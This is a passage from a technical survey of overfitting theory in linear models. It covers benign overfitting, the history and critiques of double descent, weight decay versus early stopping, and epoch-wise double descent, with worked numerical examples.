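But the student can also store part of the rule in the weak directions, where it doesn't help with new inputs. Along a strong direction, the student learns a fraction P/(P + mδ) of the teacher's weight. With P = 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and m = 100,000 weak ones, the student learns 99% of the rule if δ is 0.0001 (mδ = 10), but only 9% if δ is 0.1 (mδ = 10,000). So the weak directions must be numerous, but their total variance, mδ, must be small compared with the number of examples.

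Bartlett and colleagues made this precise for any list of variances by defining two effective ranks. Let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … be the variances of new inputs along the different directions (the eigenvalues of the true covariance, not of XXᵀ). After setting aside the k strongest directions, define

r_k = (sum of λ_i over i > k) / (largest λ_i with i > k),

R_k = (sum of λ_i over i > k)² / (sum of λ_i² over i > k).

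Both ranks equal m if the remaining m directions are equally strong, and both are much smaller if a few directions dominate. R_k is never smaller than r_k.

Let k₀ be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of P. The k₀ directions set aside are those in which the student learns in the ordinary way, and the rest store noise. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the fitted noise raises the expected test error by an amount proportional to

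σ_ε² (k₀/P + P/R), with R = R_k at k = k₀.

They proved this as a lower bound and, with high probability, as an upper bound, with constants that do not depend on the size of the problem. The k₀/P term is the usual cost of estimating k₀ weights from P noisy examples, and P/R generalises the P/m of the simple example. Overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero as the dataset grows:

- r_0/P, so that the student keeps the rule,
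- k₀/P, so that few directions suffer the ordinary cost of noise,
- P/R, so that the rest have room for the noise.

Inputs with equal variance in all directions fail this test. When N is much larger than P, k₀ is zero and P/R = P/N is small, so the noise adds little error. But r₀/P = N/P is large, so the student fails to learn most of the rule.

Variances that shrink quickly fail for the opposite reason. If λ_i = 1/i², the sum beyond the k-th direction is about 1/k, so r_k is about k. Then r_k reaches a fixed multiple of P only when k does, so k₀/P never goes to zero. There are too few weak directions of similar strength to store the noise, so the noise adds error equal to a fixed share of σ_ε² however many examples there are.

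The variances λ_i = 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) do satisfy the conditions. Their sum is finite, so r_0 stays fixed as P grows. They shrink so slowly that r_k is about k ln k and R_k is about k ln² k. k₀ is then proportional to P/ln P, and both k₀/P and P/R shrink like 1/ln P. Overfitting is therefore benign as P goes to infinity, but halving the error from noise requires roughly squaring the number of examples.

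Bartlett and colleagues showed that variances following a power law with a logarithmic factor, i^(−a) ln^(−c)(i + 1), are benign only if a = 1 and c > 1. A fixed, infinite list of variances is therefore benign only if the variances shrink barely fast enough to have a finite sum. The conditions are much easier to meet if the number of directions is finite and grows faster than P. Adding the same small variance to every direction then makes exponentially shrinking variances benign, as long as the total added variance is small compared with P but not exponentially small. The ten strong and 100,000 weak directions have this structure, and so does the latent space model when N is much larger than P and P is much larger than d.

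These results concern the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies other norms. It gives conditions for benign overfitting when the student minimises the ℓp norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute weights, for any fixed p above 1. It also shows that with other norms the input distribution can matter a great deal. When the student minimises the sum of the absolute weights (p = 1), for example, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian. The independence from the input distribution that Hastie and colleagues proved for the Euclidean norm therefore does not hold for interpolation in general.

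### The peak before it had a name

Physicists and engineers knew about the peak by 1989. In *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (1989), Vallet, Cailton and Refregier asked why the minimum-norm solution can classify its training examples very well and new ones poorly. They linked the problem to the spread of the eigenvalues of the examples' covariance matrix. According to Loog and colleagues, the same three researchers showed double descent experimentally in another paper that year, in learning curves for artificial data. In 1990, Opper and colleagues proved for particular settings that the minimum-norm solution improves on both sides of α = 1.

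Also in 1990, Krogh and Hertz added noise to the weight updates instead of the labels. Just above α = 1, this noise raised the test error in proportion to 1/(√α − 1), because the error again depended on the average of 1/λ. Below α = 1, noise in the updates also moves the weights along the frozen directions, which label noise does not affect. Nothing pulls the weights back along these directions, so they drift at random and the error grows for as long as training continues.

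Krogh and Hertz turned to label noise in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991). They plotted test error against P/N for a noise variance of 0.2 and a teacher variance of 1 (an SNR of 5), and showed how much weight decay reduced it.

In *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, a 2021 paper on double descent over training time, Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues credit Krogh and Hertz with one of the first explanations of the peak over model size. The mechanism is the same, but Krogh and Hertz always give the teacher as many weights as the student. Their curves therefore show how error changes as data are added, and include no descent caused by a larger model capturing more of the rule. Loog and colleagues name Duin's *Classifiers in almost empty spaces* (2000) as the first work to show such feature curves (error against number of features) on real data.

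Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018; journal version 2019). They proposed that as models grow, test error follows a U-shaped curve and then falls again beyond the point where the model first fits every training label. The textbook view included only the U-shaped curve and held that a model which fits its training data exactly is too large.

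In one of their main experiments, they passed P = 10,000 images of handwritten digits through N fixed random wave functions, called random Fourier features, and trained only a shallow linear network on the outputs. When N exceeded P, they used the minimum-norm solution. As N increased, the test error followed a U-shaped curve up to a sharp peak at N = P, where the classifier had no predictive ability. The length of the weight vector also peaked there. Beyond the peak, the error fell below the bottom of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

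They explained the second descent by the smoothness of the fitted function. With more features, the student can fit the same labels with a shorter weight vector, which tends to produce a smoother function. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, increasing the random features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the rescaled length of the weights from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother. This helps only if the true rule is also smooth, as it seems to be for images of digits. The paper also reported double descent in decision trees and in networks with trained hidden layers.

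Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers had overlooked the pattern because classical statistics usually worked with a small, fixed set of inputs, while studies of more flexible models almost always used regularisation, which hides the peak. Loog and colleagues replied in a letter to the journal that nobody had overlooked it, and cited the work from 1989 onwards. They agreed that Belkin and colleagues had gone well beyond that earlier work by showing the same curve in other kinds of models.

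### Does the curve mix two kinds of complexity?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that the double descent curves for trees, boosting and linear regression do not contradict the textbook U-shaped curve. In their view, the horizontal axis of these plots combines two ways of making a model more complex, and the second descent begins where the plot switches from one to the other.

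The case is clearest for decision trees. Belkin and colleagues let a single tree grow more leaves. Once it had as many as it could use, they added parameters by averaging over more trees. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied one quantity at a time. As the number of leaves increased, the error followed a U or levelled off, and as the number of trees increased, it fell steadily. Double descent appeared only when they joined the two curves, and they could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees at a different point. They found the same result for boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors.

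In linear regression no switch is visible, so Curth and colleagues analyzed the minimum-norm solution itself. They proved that when N exceeds P, it is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step constructs P new variables from the N original ones, using only the inputs and not the labels. The second fits the labels by ordinary least squares with those P variables. Up to N = P, each new input adds a fitted weight. Beyond that, the number of fitted weights stays at P, and a new input only changes the variables they apply to.

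They then separated the steps in the random-feature experiment by keeping only the k constructed variables along which the inputs vary most. With the total number of features fixed, the error followed a U-shaped curve as k increased. With k fixed, adding features lowered the error. By changing the order in which they increased k and the number of features, they could move the peak away from N = P or produce several peaks. They also proposed a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses to predict new examples. When they plotted the error against this measure, the double descent curves became ordinary U shapes, because the effective number of parameters does not increase beyond N = P.

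The objection is convincing for trees and boosting, because the experimenter chose when to change the method, but it is weaker for linear regression. Hastie and colleagues define the minimum-norm solution the same way for every N, and gradient descent from zero weights finds it on both sides of the peak without changing the procedure. For that method, the peak is always at N = P. Curth and colleagues moved the peak by using a different method, in which the user chooses how many constructed variables to keep.

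The two accounts also agree on why a student with N far above P does not behave like one with N freely adjustable weights. The weights that Curth and colleagues describe as not fitted are the frozen directions of Advani and Saxe. The accounts disagree about whether to call the larger student more complex. Belkin and colleagues used the number of parameters as their measure of complexity, but they too warned that it doesn't necessarily measure how well a model suits a problem.

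Counting parameters differently can't remove the peak that appears as examples are added, because the test error still rises while the model and training method stay fixed. The two-step description helps explain this peak. Below α = 1, each new example also adds a direction in which the student fits noise, whereas above α = 1 it only improves the estimates along directions the student already fits.

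## Weight decay and early stopping compared

Weight decay and early stopping both prevent the very large weights that cause the error peak at α = 1. For a shallow student, they differ only in how strongly they hold back each mode.

### Two filters on the same modes

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, so the student minimises

½|y − wX|² + (γ/2)|w|²,

where γ is the strength of the penalty. Statisticians call this method ridge regression.

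Without a penalty, unlimited training takes the student's weight along a mode to z̄ + ε̃/√λ, the teacher's weight plus fitted noise. Weight decay multiplies this end point by

λ/(λ + γ),

while stopping at time t, after a start from zero weights, multiplies it by

1 − e^(−λt/τ).

Both factors are close to 1 when λ is large and close to 0 when λ is small, so both methods limit the student's learning mainly along the poorly covered directions. For small λ, the factor is about λ/γ for weight decay and λt/τ for early stopping, so stopping at time t corresponds roughly to a penalty of γ = τ/t.

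If f is the factor for a mode, the mode error is

(1 − f)² + f²/(λ·SNR).

The two terms are again the unlearned part of the rule and the fitted noise. Their sum is lowest at

f = λ/(λ + 1/SNR),

where the mode error is 1/(1 + λ·SNR). Weight decay produces exactly this factor when γ = 1/SNR. One penalty is therefore best for every mode at once, and it does not depend on the amount of data. Advani and Saxe obtained the same value by minimising the total test error.

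### What the best penalty achieves

Averaging 1/(1 + λ·SNR) over the Marchenko-Pastur distribution gives the test error with the best penalty, in units of σ_w²:

½[1 − α − γ + √((γ + α − 1)² + 4γ)] + γ, with γ = 1/SNR.

At an SNR of 5, the best penalty is 0.2, with these results:

| α | Test error without a penalty, after unlimited training | Test error with the best penalty | Squared length of the weights with the best penalty (teacher = 1) |
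|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

With the penalty, the error no longer peaks but falls steadily as the dataset grows. The penalty lowers the error only slightly at α = 0.5 and α = 2, where the gap in the spectrum already limits how much noise the student fits. The student's weight vector is always shorter than the teacher's, but its length approaches the teacher's as the dataset grows.

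If the teacher's weights and the noise are Gaussian, no other method has a lower average test error. Given the training set, Bayes' rule assigns each candidate teacher w a probability proportional to

exp(−|y − wX|²/(2σ_ε²) − |w|²/(2σ_w²)).

Multiplying the exponent by −σ_ε² gives the quantity that weight decay minimises when γ = 1/SNR, so weight decay with this γ finds the most probable teacher. The distribution over teachers is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, which is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Advani and Saxe state the result for Gaussian inputs, but it holds for any inputs because the argument takes them as given.

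The Gaussian assumption about the teacher matters. If most of the teacher's weights are exactly zero, for example, a method that searches for the few non-zero ones can do better. But the comparison between weight decay and early stopping doesn't need this assumption, because their average errors depend only on the means and variances of the weights and the noise.

### Why more data stops hurting

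*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best penalty removes the peak for datasets and models of any size, not only in the limit of large P and N. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions, but allows any fixed linear teacher.

Their proof uses the fact that a new example can raise the eigenvalues of XXᵀ but never lower them. Below α = 1, it turns one zero eigenvalue into a positive one, λ. Without a penalty, the error along that direction changes from 1 to 1/(λ·SNR), which is very large if λ is tiny. With the best penalty, it changes from 1 to 1/(1 + λ·SNR), which is always lower. The same reasoning covers every other mode, so the expected test error can't rise. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved this for any fixed penalty stronger than the best one.

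A similar result holds for model size. Here the student is trained on a random projection of the inputs onto N dimensions, and the number of examples stays fixed. Increasing N never raises the expected error if the penalty is optimal for each N.

Inputs with unequal variances are harder to analyse. In one simulation by Nakkiran and colleagues, the inputs had 30 dimensions, half with variance 10 and half with variance 1, and the rule depended almost entirely on the low-variance half. Without a penalty, the error peaked near 15 and 30 examples, but with the best penalty for each dataset size, it fell steadily as the number of examples grew. They conjectured that the best penalty has this effect for Gaussian inputs with any variances. They checked a sufficient condition numerically in many cases, but did not prove the conjecture.

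For some distributions, more data can raise the expected error even when γ is tuned for each dataset size, as they showed with a two-dimensional counterexample. With probability 0.98, the input is (1, 0) and the label is exactly 1. Otherwise the input is (0, 1) and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The clean direction needs almost no penalty and the noisy one needs a very strong penalty, but the same γ applies to both. With the best γ, the expected error rises from less than 8.157 with one example to more than 8.179 with two. The increase is tiny, and it depends on noise that differs greatly between directions.

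Nakkiran and colleagues also trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. With the best weight decay for each width, test error fell almost steadily as the networks grew wider, but no single strength was best for all widths.

### One stopping time for all modes

Early stopping gives a mode its ideal factor if training ends at

t = (τ/λ) log(1 + λ·SNR).

If each mode could stop at its own time, early stopping would therefore match the best weight decay exactly. In a real training run, however, all modes stop together. At an SNR of 5, a common stopping time of 3τ compares with the best penalty as follows:

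| λ | Best stopping time for this mode | Factor f with γ = 0.2 | Factor f at t = 3τ | Mode error with γ = 0.2 | Mode error at t = 3τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9τ | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 4.1τ | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.8τ | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.8τ | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

The compromise does little harm because the modes' best stopping times differ much less than their learning speeds. A mode with λ = 0.01 learns 400 times more slowly than one with λ = 4, but its best stopping time is only about six times later. As λ approaches zero, the best time rises toward a limit of SNR·τ, here 5τ. The strong modes have nearly finished learning by then, and they fit little noise, so training them longer adds almost no error.

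At α = 1, the lowest test error is 0.568 with a common stopping time and 0.558 with the best weight decay. Advani and Saxe compared the two methods over a range of α at an SNR of 5. The difference was always under 3% and largest near α = 1, where the eigenvalues are most spread out.

Ali and colleagues described the mismatch in another way. They proved that stopping at time t is equivalent to weight decay with a separate strength for each mode, which in the present notation is

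λ/(e^(λt/τ) − 1).

At 3τ, this strength is about 0.33 for very small λ, 0.05 for λ = 1 and almost zero for λ = 4, whereas the ideal is 0.2 for every λ. Early stopping therefore shrinks weak directions slightly too much and strong ones too little.

Both methods also help when poorly tuned. At α = 1 and an SNR of 5, the optimal test error is 0.56, and a student that always predicts zero has an error of 1.2. A penalty ten times too weak gives 0.88, and one ten times too strong gives 0.79. Stopping ten times too late (at 30τ) gives 0.90, and stopping ten times too early gives 0.85.

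### Large initial weights

Early stopping keeps the student close to its starting point, which helps only if the starting point is a good guess. Suppose the initial weights are random, with a variance of INR times that of the teacher's weights. The best stopping time for a mode becomes

t = (τ/λ) log(1 + (1 + INR)·λ·SNR),

and the lowest error along it is (1 + INR)/(1 + (1 + INR)·λ·SNR). Training has to continue for longer, because the student must unlearn its initial weights as well as learn the teacher's.

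If every mode could stop at its own best time, the test error at an SNR of 5 would be:

| INR | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.39 |

At α = 2, large initial weights only remove the benefit of early stopping, and the error approaches the 0.40 of a fully trained student. At α = 0.5, almost all of the increase in error comes from the frozen half of the directions. Advani and Saxe showed that at α = 1 and with little noise, the avoidable error (the part above the noise floor) grows with the square root of 1 + INR. No directions are frozen at α = 1, but the weights along some change so slowly that their initial values persist until noise has built up along others.

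A single stopping time does worse than the table shows, because large initial weights also spread the best stopping times for different values of λ further apart. At an INR of 9, the best time is 3.9τ for λ = 1 but close to 50τ for very small λ. Advani and Saxe found that early stopping was no longer close to optimal when the initial weights were large.

Weight decay shrinks the weights along the frozen directions by the factor e^(−γt/τ), so their initial values disappear if training lasts long enough. With a weak penalty, this can take so long that test error keeps falling well after the student has fitted its training set.

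### Which method is better?

Recent papers seem to disagree on how the two methods compare. Ali and colleagues compared them at matched settings, γ = τ/t. Since e^(−x) is never larger than 1/(1 + x), the stopped student learns at least as much of the rule along every mode as the student with weight decay. It may also fit more noise, but its factor f is at most 1.2985 times as large, so its error from noise is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. If new inputs vary equally in all directions, the avoidable error of early stopping is therefore at most 1.69 times that of weight decay, for any teacher and stopping time.

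When the teacher's weights have the same variance in every direction and each method uses its best setting, the bound on the ratio falls to 1.22. Even this bound is pessimistic, because the ratio could reach it only if every mode had an eigenvalue near 3.2/SNR. With equal eigenvalues, though, one stopping time would suit every mode and the ratio would be exactly 1. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, Ali and colleagues found that the lowest avoidable errors of the two methods differed by only 0.4%.

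Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, reach a conclusion less favourable to early stopping. They also assume that the teacher's weights have the same variance in every direction, and they prove that stopped gradient descent then never quite matches the best weight decay if the examples have at least two different non-zero eigenvalues and new inputs vary along the corresponding directions. This is because a single stopping time can't be ideal for two different eigenvalues, as the table of modes shows.

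They recommend training with a penalty and not stopping early. With weight decay, the factor at time t has the same form as in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel model, with γ in place of their constant b:

f = λ/(λ + γ) · (1 − e^(−(λ+γ)t/τ)).

If γ is at least 1/SNR, this factor rises towards its final value without passing the ideal one, so the test error falls throughout training. If γ equals 1/SNR, the error approaches the optimum.

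To set the penalty, one needs to know the SNR. Stark and Steinberger estimate it from two measurements, the squared lengths of the label vector y and of yXᵀ. The expected value of each is a known combination of σ_w² and σ_ε²:

|y|²: σ_w² tr(XXᵀ) + σ_ε² P,

|yXᵀ|²: σ_w² tr((XXᵀ)²) + σ_ε² tr(XXᵀ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. Solving the two equations gives both variances. This takes about as much computation as fitting one student with weight decay, whereas cross-validation (testing many penalties on held-out examples) costs that much for every penalty it tries. Early stopping avoids this expense in a different way, since a single training run passes through all the stopping times.

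Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) proved in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that the avoidable error of gradient descent, stopped at a suitable time, is always at most a constant multiple of that of weight decay with any penalty γ ≥ 0. On some problems, though, even the best weight decay has a larger avoidable error than early stopping, by a factor that grows as a power of P.

Weight decay loses on these problems because its factor changes only gradually with λ. Suppose 10,000 examples give λ = 100 along one strong direction and λ = 1 along each of 100 weak ones, and new inputs vary in the same proportions. The noise variance is 1, and the teacher has a weight of 10 along the strong direction and none along the others. The best settings are then:

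| Method | Best setting | Share of the rule left unlearned | Share of the noise kept along weak directions | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | γ ≈ 2.5 | 2.4% | 29% | 0.0015 |
| Early stopping | t ≈ 0.06τ | 0.25% | 6% | 0.00014 |

Weight decay strong enough to suppress the noise along the weak directions also shrinks the weight that encodes the rule. Early stopping can suppress this noise while preserving more of the rule, because the unlearned share of the rule falls exponentially with λt/τ, while under weight decay it falls only as γ/λ.

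Wu and colleagues worked out how this advantage grows when the input variances follow a power law, i^(−a) with a > 1. A parameter r describes how strongly the rule concentrates along the directions with the most variance. With the best stopping time, the avoidable error shrinks at least as fast as

P^(−2ar/(1+2ar))

for every r, and no method can guarantee a faster rate. Weight decay achieves the same rate up to r = 1. Beyond that, on some problems, it improves no faster than P^(−2a/(1+2a)), however concentrated the rule is. With a = 2 and r = 3, the exponents are −0.92 and −0.80. Leaving constants aside, this amounts to a factor of about five at a million examples.

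The three papers' results are consistent once they are separated by type of teacher. For a teacher whose weights have the same variance in every direction, the best weight decay always outperforms early stopping, but by at most 22% of the avoidable error. Wu and colleagues compare only rates, so they treat the two methods as equal in this case. For a teacher concentrated along strong directions, early stopping can outperform weight decay by an arbitrarily large factor. Stark and Steinberger don't cover this case in their theorems, and they note that their results fail if the teacher lies along the leading eigenvector.

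The constant factor also differs between papers. Ali and colleagues could not determine whether their 1.69 bound on the error for new inputs holds for every fixed teacher when those inputs have unequal variances. Wu and colleagues proved a bound of this kind without assuming that the teacher's weights have equal variance, but their constant may exceed 1.69. It depends on the SNR and on how heavy the tails of the input distribution are. Their proof also requires the inputs to have independent components after rescaling.

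### When weak directions already act as a penalty

In the simple model of benign overfitting, with m weak directions of variance δ, a student without a penalty learns a fraction P/(P + mδ) of the teacher's weight along a strong direction. With weight decay, this fraction becomes

P/(P + mδ + γ).

The weak directions therefore act like a penalty of strength mδ. If mδ exceeds the ideal strength, the best γ is negative, which enlarges the student's weights instead of shrinking them.

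The earlier case had ten strong and 100,000 weak directions, with 1,000 examples and mδ = 10. If the teacher's weight there is 1 along each strong direction and the noise variance is 0.01, the best γ is about −4, which lowers the avoidable error by about a third compared with no penalty. A more negative γ would recover more of the rule but also magnify the noise stored in the weak directions.

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) showed that the best penalty can be zero or negative for real high-dimensional data, and traced this to the built-in penalty from weak input directions. This happens only when the rule being learned lies along strong input directions. If the teacher's weights have equal variance in all directions, the best penalty is 1/SNR, which is always positive.

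Early stopping can't undo the built-in penalty either, because its factor never exceeds 1. Wu and colleagues used this limit to construct a problem on which stochastic gradient descent does better than gradient descent. The rule depends on only one direction, along which the inputs have variance P^(−0.9). The inputs also have a total variance of about 1 spread over at least P² weak directions. Gradient descent can learn at most a fraction P^0.1/(P^0.1 + 1) of the rule, by the same formula as before. Its avoidable error therefore shrinks no faster than P^(−0.2), even without noise and with any stopping time.

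Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once has an error of order (log P)/P on this problem. Because it never revisits an example, storing earlier labels in the weak directions can't reduce its error on later ones, and it keeps learning along the strong direction. This is consistent with Paquette and colleagues' proof that stochastic gradient descent is never better than gradient flow, because they studied many passes through the same data.

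The advantage appears only for extremely large datasets. With the step sizes in the theorem, a single pass of stochastic gradient descent through a million examples would leave more than four fifths of the rule unlearned, while gradient descent would leave about a fifth. Wu and colleagues also proved that stopped gradient descent is never worse than single-pass stochastic gradient descent by more than a constant factor if the input variances shrink quickly and without sudden drops, as in a power law. This condition essentially excludes the spectra that allow benign overfitting. They left open whether stopped gradient descent can always match weight decay when γ may be negative.

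### Early stopping in classification

Early stopping matters more in logistic regression, where a linear student predicts the probability of one of two labels. If the student has more weights than examples, it can usually classify the whole training set correctly. Larger weights then keep lowering the training loss, so gradient descent increases them without limit, although their direction converges to the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

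Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied this case with Gaussian inputs and a teacher that draws labels at random from a logistic model. With a suitable stopping time, the student's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. Without early stopping, they approach 0 or 1 and remain wrong however large the dataset is. The student's expected logistic loss on new examples (the penalty for assigning a low probability to the true label) then grows to infinity.

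The damage extends to the predicted labels. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues proved that the error rate of every linear classifier that fits all the training labels exceeds the best possible error rate by at least a constant times 1/√(log P). Halving this lower bound requires raising the number of examples, P, to the fourth power. A student stopped early needs only polynomially many examples to reach a given accuracy. The suitable stopping time in these theorems depends on the unknown teacher, so in practice one would have to choose it with held-out examples.

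Wu and colleagues note that their guarantees extend easily to a student with a penalty, so these results don't show that stopping is better than weight decay. For any smooth convex training error, they proved that, at matched settings, the stopped and penalised weight vectors point within 45 degrees of each other, and the stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one. But the distance between the two vectors can still grow without limit as training continues and the penalty weakens, as they showed with an example of logistic regression on only two training points.

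*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives a related guarantee for the same broad class of training errors. If the penalty γ|w|² matches the stopping time, the stopped student's training error plus a quarter of its penalty is no larger than the lowest sum of training error and full penalty that any student can reach. *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* (Wegel, Kur and Rebeschini, 2026) extends the comparison to mirror descent, a version of gradient descent that measures the distance between weight vectors differently. Under suitable conditions, the worst-case error of mirror descent at the best stopping time is within a constant factor of that of least squares with the weights confined to a convex set. The paper measures this error only at the training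 inputs, with the noise removed, so the result doesn't cover new inputs.

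## Test error that falls twice or falls late

Early stopping loses little when every direction in the data reaches its best point at about the same time. If some directions take hundreds of times longer than others, the test error can fall, rise and fall again within one training run, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. In grokking, the test error stays high until long after the student has fitted its training data, then falls. Both patterns arise when parts of the error change at very different speeds.

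### Two modes at different speeds

Suppose the test error is the sum of two modes, each contributing

a e^(−2λt) + b(1 − e^(−λt))²,

with time in units of τ. As in the mode solution for a shallow student, a is the initial error from the unlearned rule and b is the final error from fitted noise. The fast mode has λ = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.5. The slow mode has λ = 0.01, a = 1 and b = 0.1.

| Time | Fast mode | Slow mode | Total error |
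|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 240 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| unlimited | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Each mode's error falls and then rises, with its minimum at t = (1/λ) log(1 + a/b). The total error has two minima because the fast mode fits nearly all of its noise before the slow mode learns much of the rule.

The shape of the test error curve depends on the noise variance. Below about 40% of this noise variance, the slow mode's improvement always outweighs the fast mode's overfitting, and the bump disappears. At three times this noise variance, the total error still has two minima, but the early one is lower, at 1.59 versus 1.73.

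### Where the second descent comes from

Slow directions do the most harm in the theory of Advani and Saxe, so they cannot produce a late improvement there. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, analysed linear regression in which the inputs have a different variance v_i along each direction. With many more examples than weights, λ_i is close to Pv_i, and the test error above the noise floor is approximately the sum over all directions of

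v_i w̄_i² e^(−2λ_i t/τ) + (σ_ε²/P)(1 − e^(−λ_i t/τ))².

Low variance along a direction slows learning there, but it also reduces the effect of a wrong weight on new inputs. The two effects cancel in the noise term, so the final error from fitted noise is σ_ε²/P in every direction. The two-mode example has this form if the fast mode represents five directions, each with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and the slow mode represents one.

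For the test error to fall late, the slow directions must have large teacher weights as well as low variance. The best stopping time for a direction is never later than τw̄_i²/σ_ε², however small λ_i is. If the teacher's weights were all equal, every direction would be past its best point by that time, and the error could not fall afterwards. In the two-mode example, the teacher's weight along the slow direction is about 22 times its weight along each fast one. Heckel and Yilmaz illustrate the effect with two inputs whose standard deviations are 1 and 0.15 and whose teacher weights are 1.5 and 10. Both inputs contribute equally to the labels, but the student learns the lower-variance one 44 times more slowly.

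Pezeshki and colleagues built the same imbalance into a teacher-student model. Their teacher acts on hidden variables of equal variance, and in one example the student receives half of them at full strength and the rest at a hundredth of it. To reproduce the rule, it needs weights a hundred times as large on the weak inputs. They solved the model with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and described the student by two numbers. R measures its alignment with the teacher and Q the squared length of its weights, both adjusted for the strength of the inputs. With a noiseless teacher, half the mean squared error on new inputs is

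½(1 + Q − 2R).

The error rises while Q grows more than twice as fast as R, and falls again when the slow inputs start to improve the alignment. If the strengths differ by a factor of 100,000, the student practically never learns the slow inputs, so only the first descent and the rise remain.

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) obtained double descent with inputs of equal variance. They added label noise only along directions with above-average eigenvalues, which left the slow directions clean. In this model, a second descent appears only when α is near 1 and the noise exceeds a threshold. Above a second, higher threshold, the early minimum becomes lower than the late one, as in the two-mode example.

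These explanations compete with an earlier one. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reported epoch-wise double descent in image classifiers and proposed that longer training acts like a larger model, because both increase the number of examples a network can fit. The test error would then peak when that number reaches the size of the training set. The linear results don't support this as a general explanation, since Heckel and Yilmaz found a second descent in students with far fewer weights than examples.

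### What a second layer adds

In a shallow linear network, only the variance of the inputs determines which directions are slow. Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, showed that with a second layer the correlation between inputs and outputs matters as well. They chose initial weights that line up with the modes, so that each mode evolves separately. If u is the product of a mode's two weights, then

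du/dt = √(c² + 4η²u²) · (s − λu).

Here s is the strength of the input-output correlation along the mode, λ is the variance of the inputs along it, and η is the geometric mean of the two layers' step sizes. The constant c measures the imbalance between the two weights at the start. Late in training, u approaches its final value s/λ at the rate

√(c²λ² + 4η²s²).

If the first layer stays fixed, η is zero and the rate depends only on λ, as in a shallow network. If the weights start balanced, c is zero and the rate depends only on s. The network can then learn two directions with the same input variance at very different speeds because one is less correlated with the output.

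Each mode's error still has at most one minimum, so double descent again requires a sum of several modes. Between the two minima the total must reach a peak, where its curve bends downwards, so at least one mode's curve must bend downwards there too. In a shallow network, this happens only if the overfitting of the fast mode levels off while the slow mode is still improving. For zero initial weights, Olmin and Lindsten turned this into a necessary condition:

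log(2/ρ_fast) ≤ (λ_fast/λ_slow) · log(1/ρ_slow),

where ρ is the share of a mode's final weight that comes from noise. With ρ = 0.5 for the fast mode and 0.8 for the slow one, the fast mode must learn at least 6.2 times faster.

With a second layer, the peak can also arise in another way. Modes that start with small weights go through a plateau before they learn, so a late mode's error may still be falling faster and faster after an early mode has begun to overfit. This acceleration can produce the peak even if the early mode's overfitting has not yet levelled off.

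In simulations with ten modes in two groups, raising the input variance of one group produced double descent in both one-layer and two-layer networks. Raising its input-output correlation did so only when both layers were trained. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the groups differ too much, one dominates the sum and hides the second descent. The analysis also assumes enough training examples that the inputs' sample variances are close to the true ones, so it leaves out the small eigenvalues that arise by chance and cause the error peak at α = 1.

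### Choosing when to stop

A common rule stops training when the error on held-out examples has not improved for a fixed number of epochs. In the two-mode example, this rule would usually stop training near the first minimum and leave the error at 1.31 instead of 0.59. The error does not fall below 1.31 again until t ≈ 10.5, so the waiting period would have to be about nine times as long as the time taken to reach the first minimum.

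The training error can show that the student still has more to fit when the test error reaches its first minimum. In Heckel and Yilmaz's setting, with many more examples than weights, the training error's excess over its final value is the sum of (a + b)e^(−2λt) over the modes. At the first minimum of the test error, this excess is still 48% of its initial value. But whether further training helps depends on whether the remainder is mostly rule or mostly noise, which the excess doesn't show.

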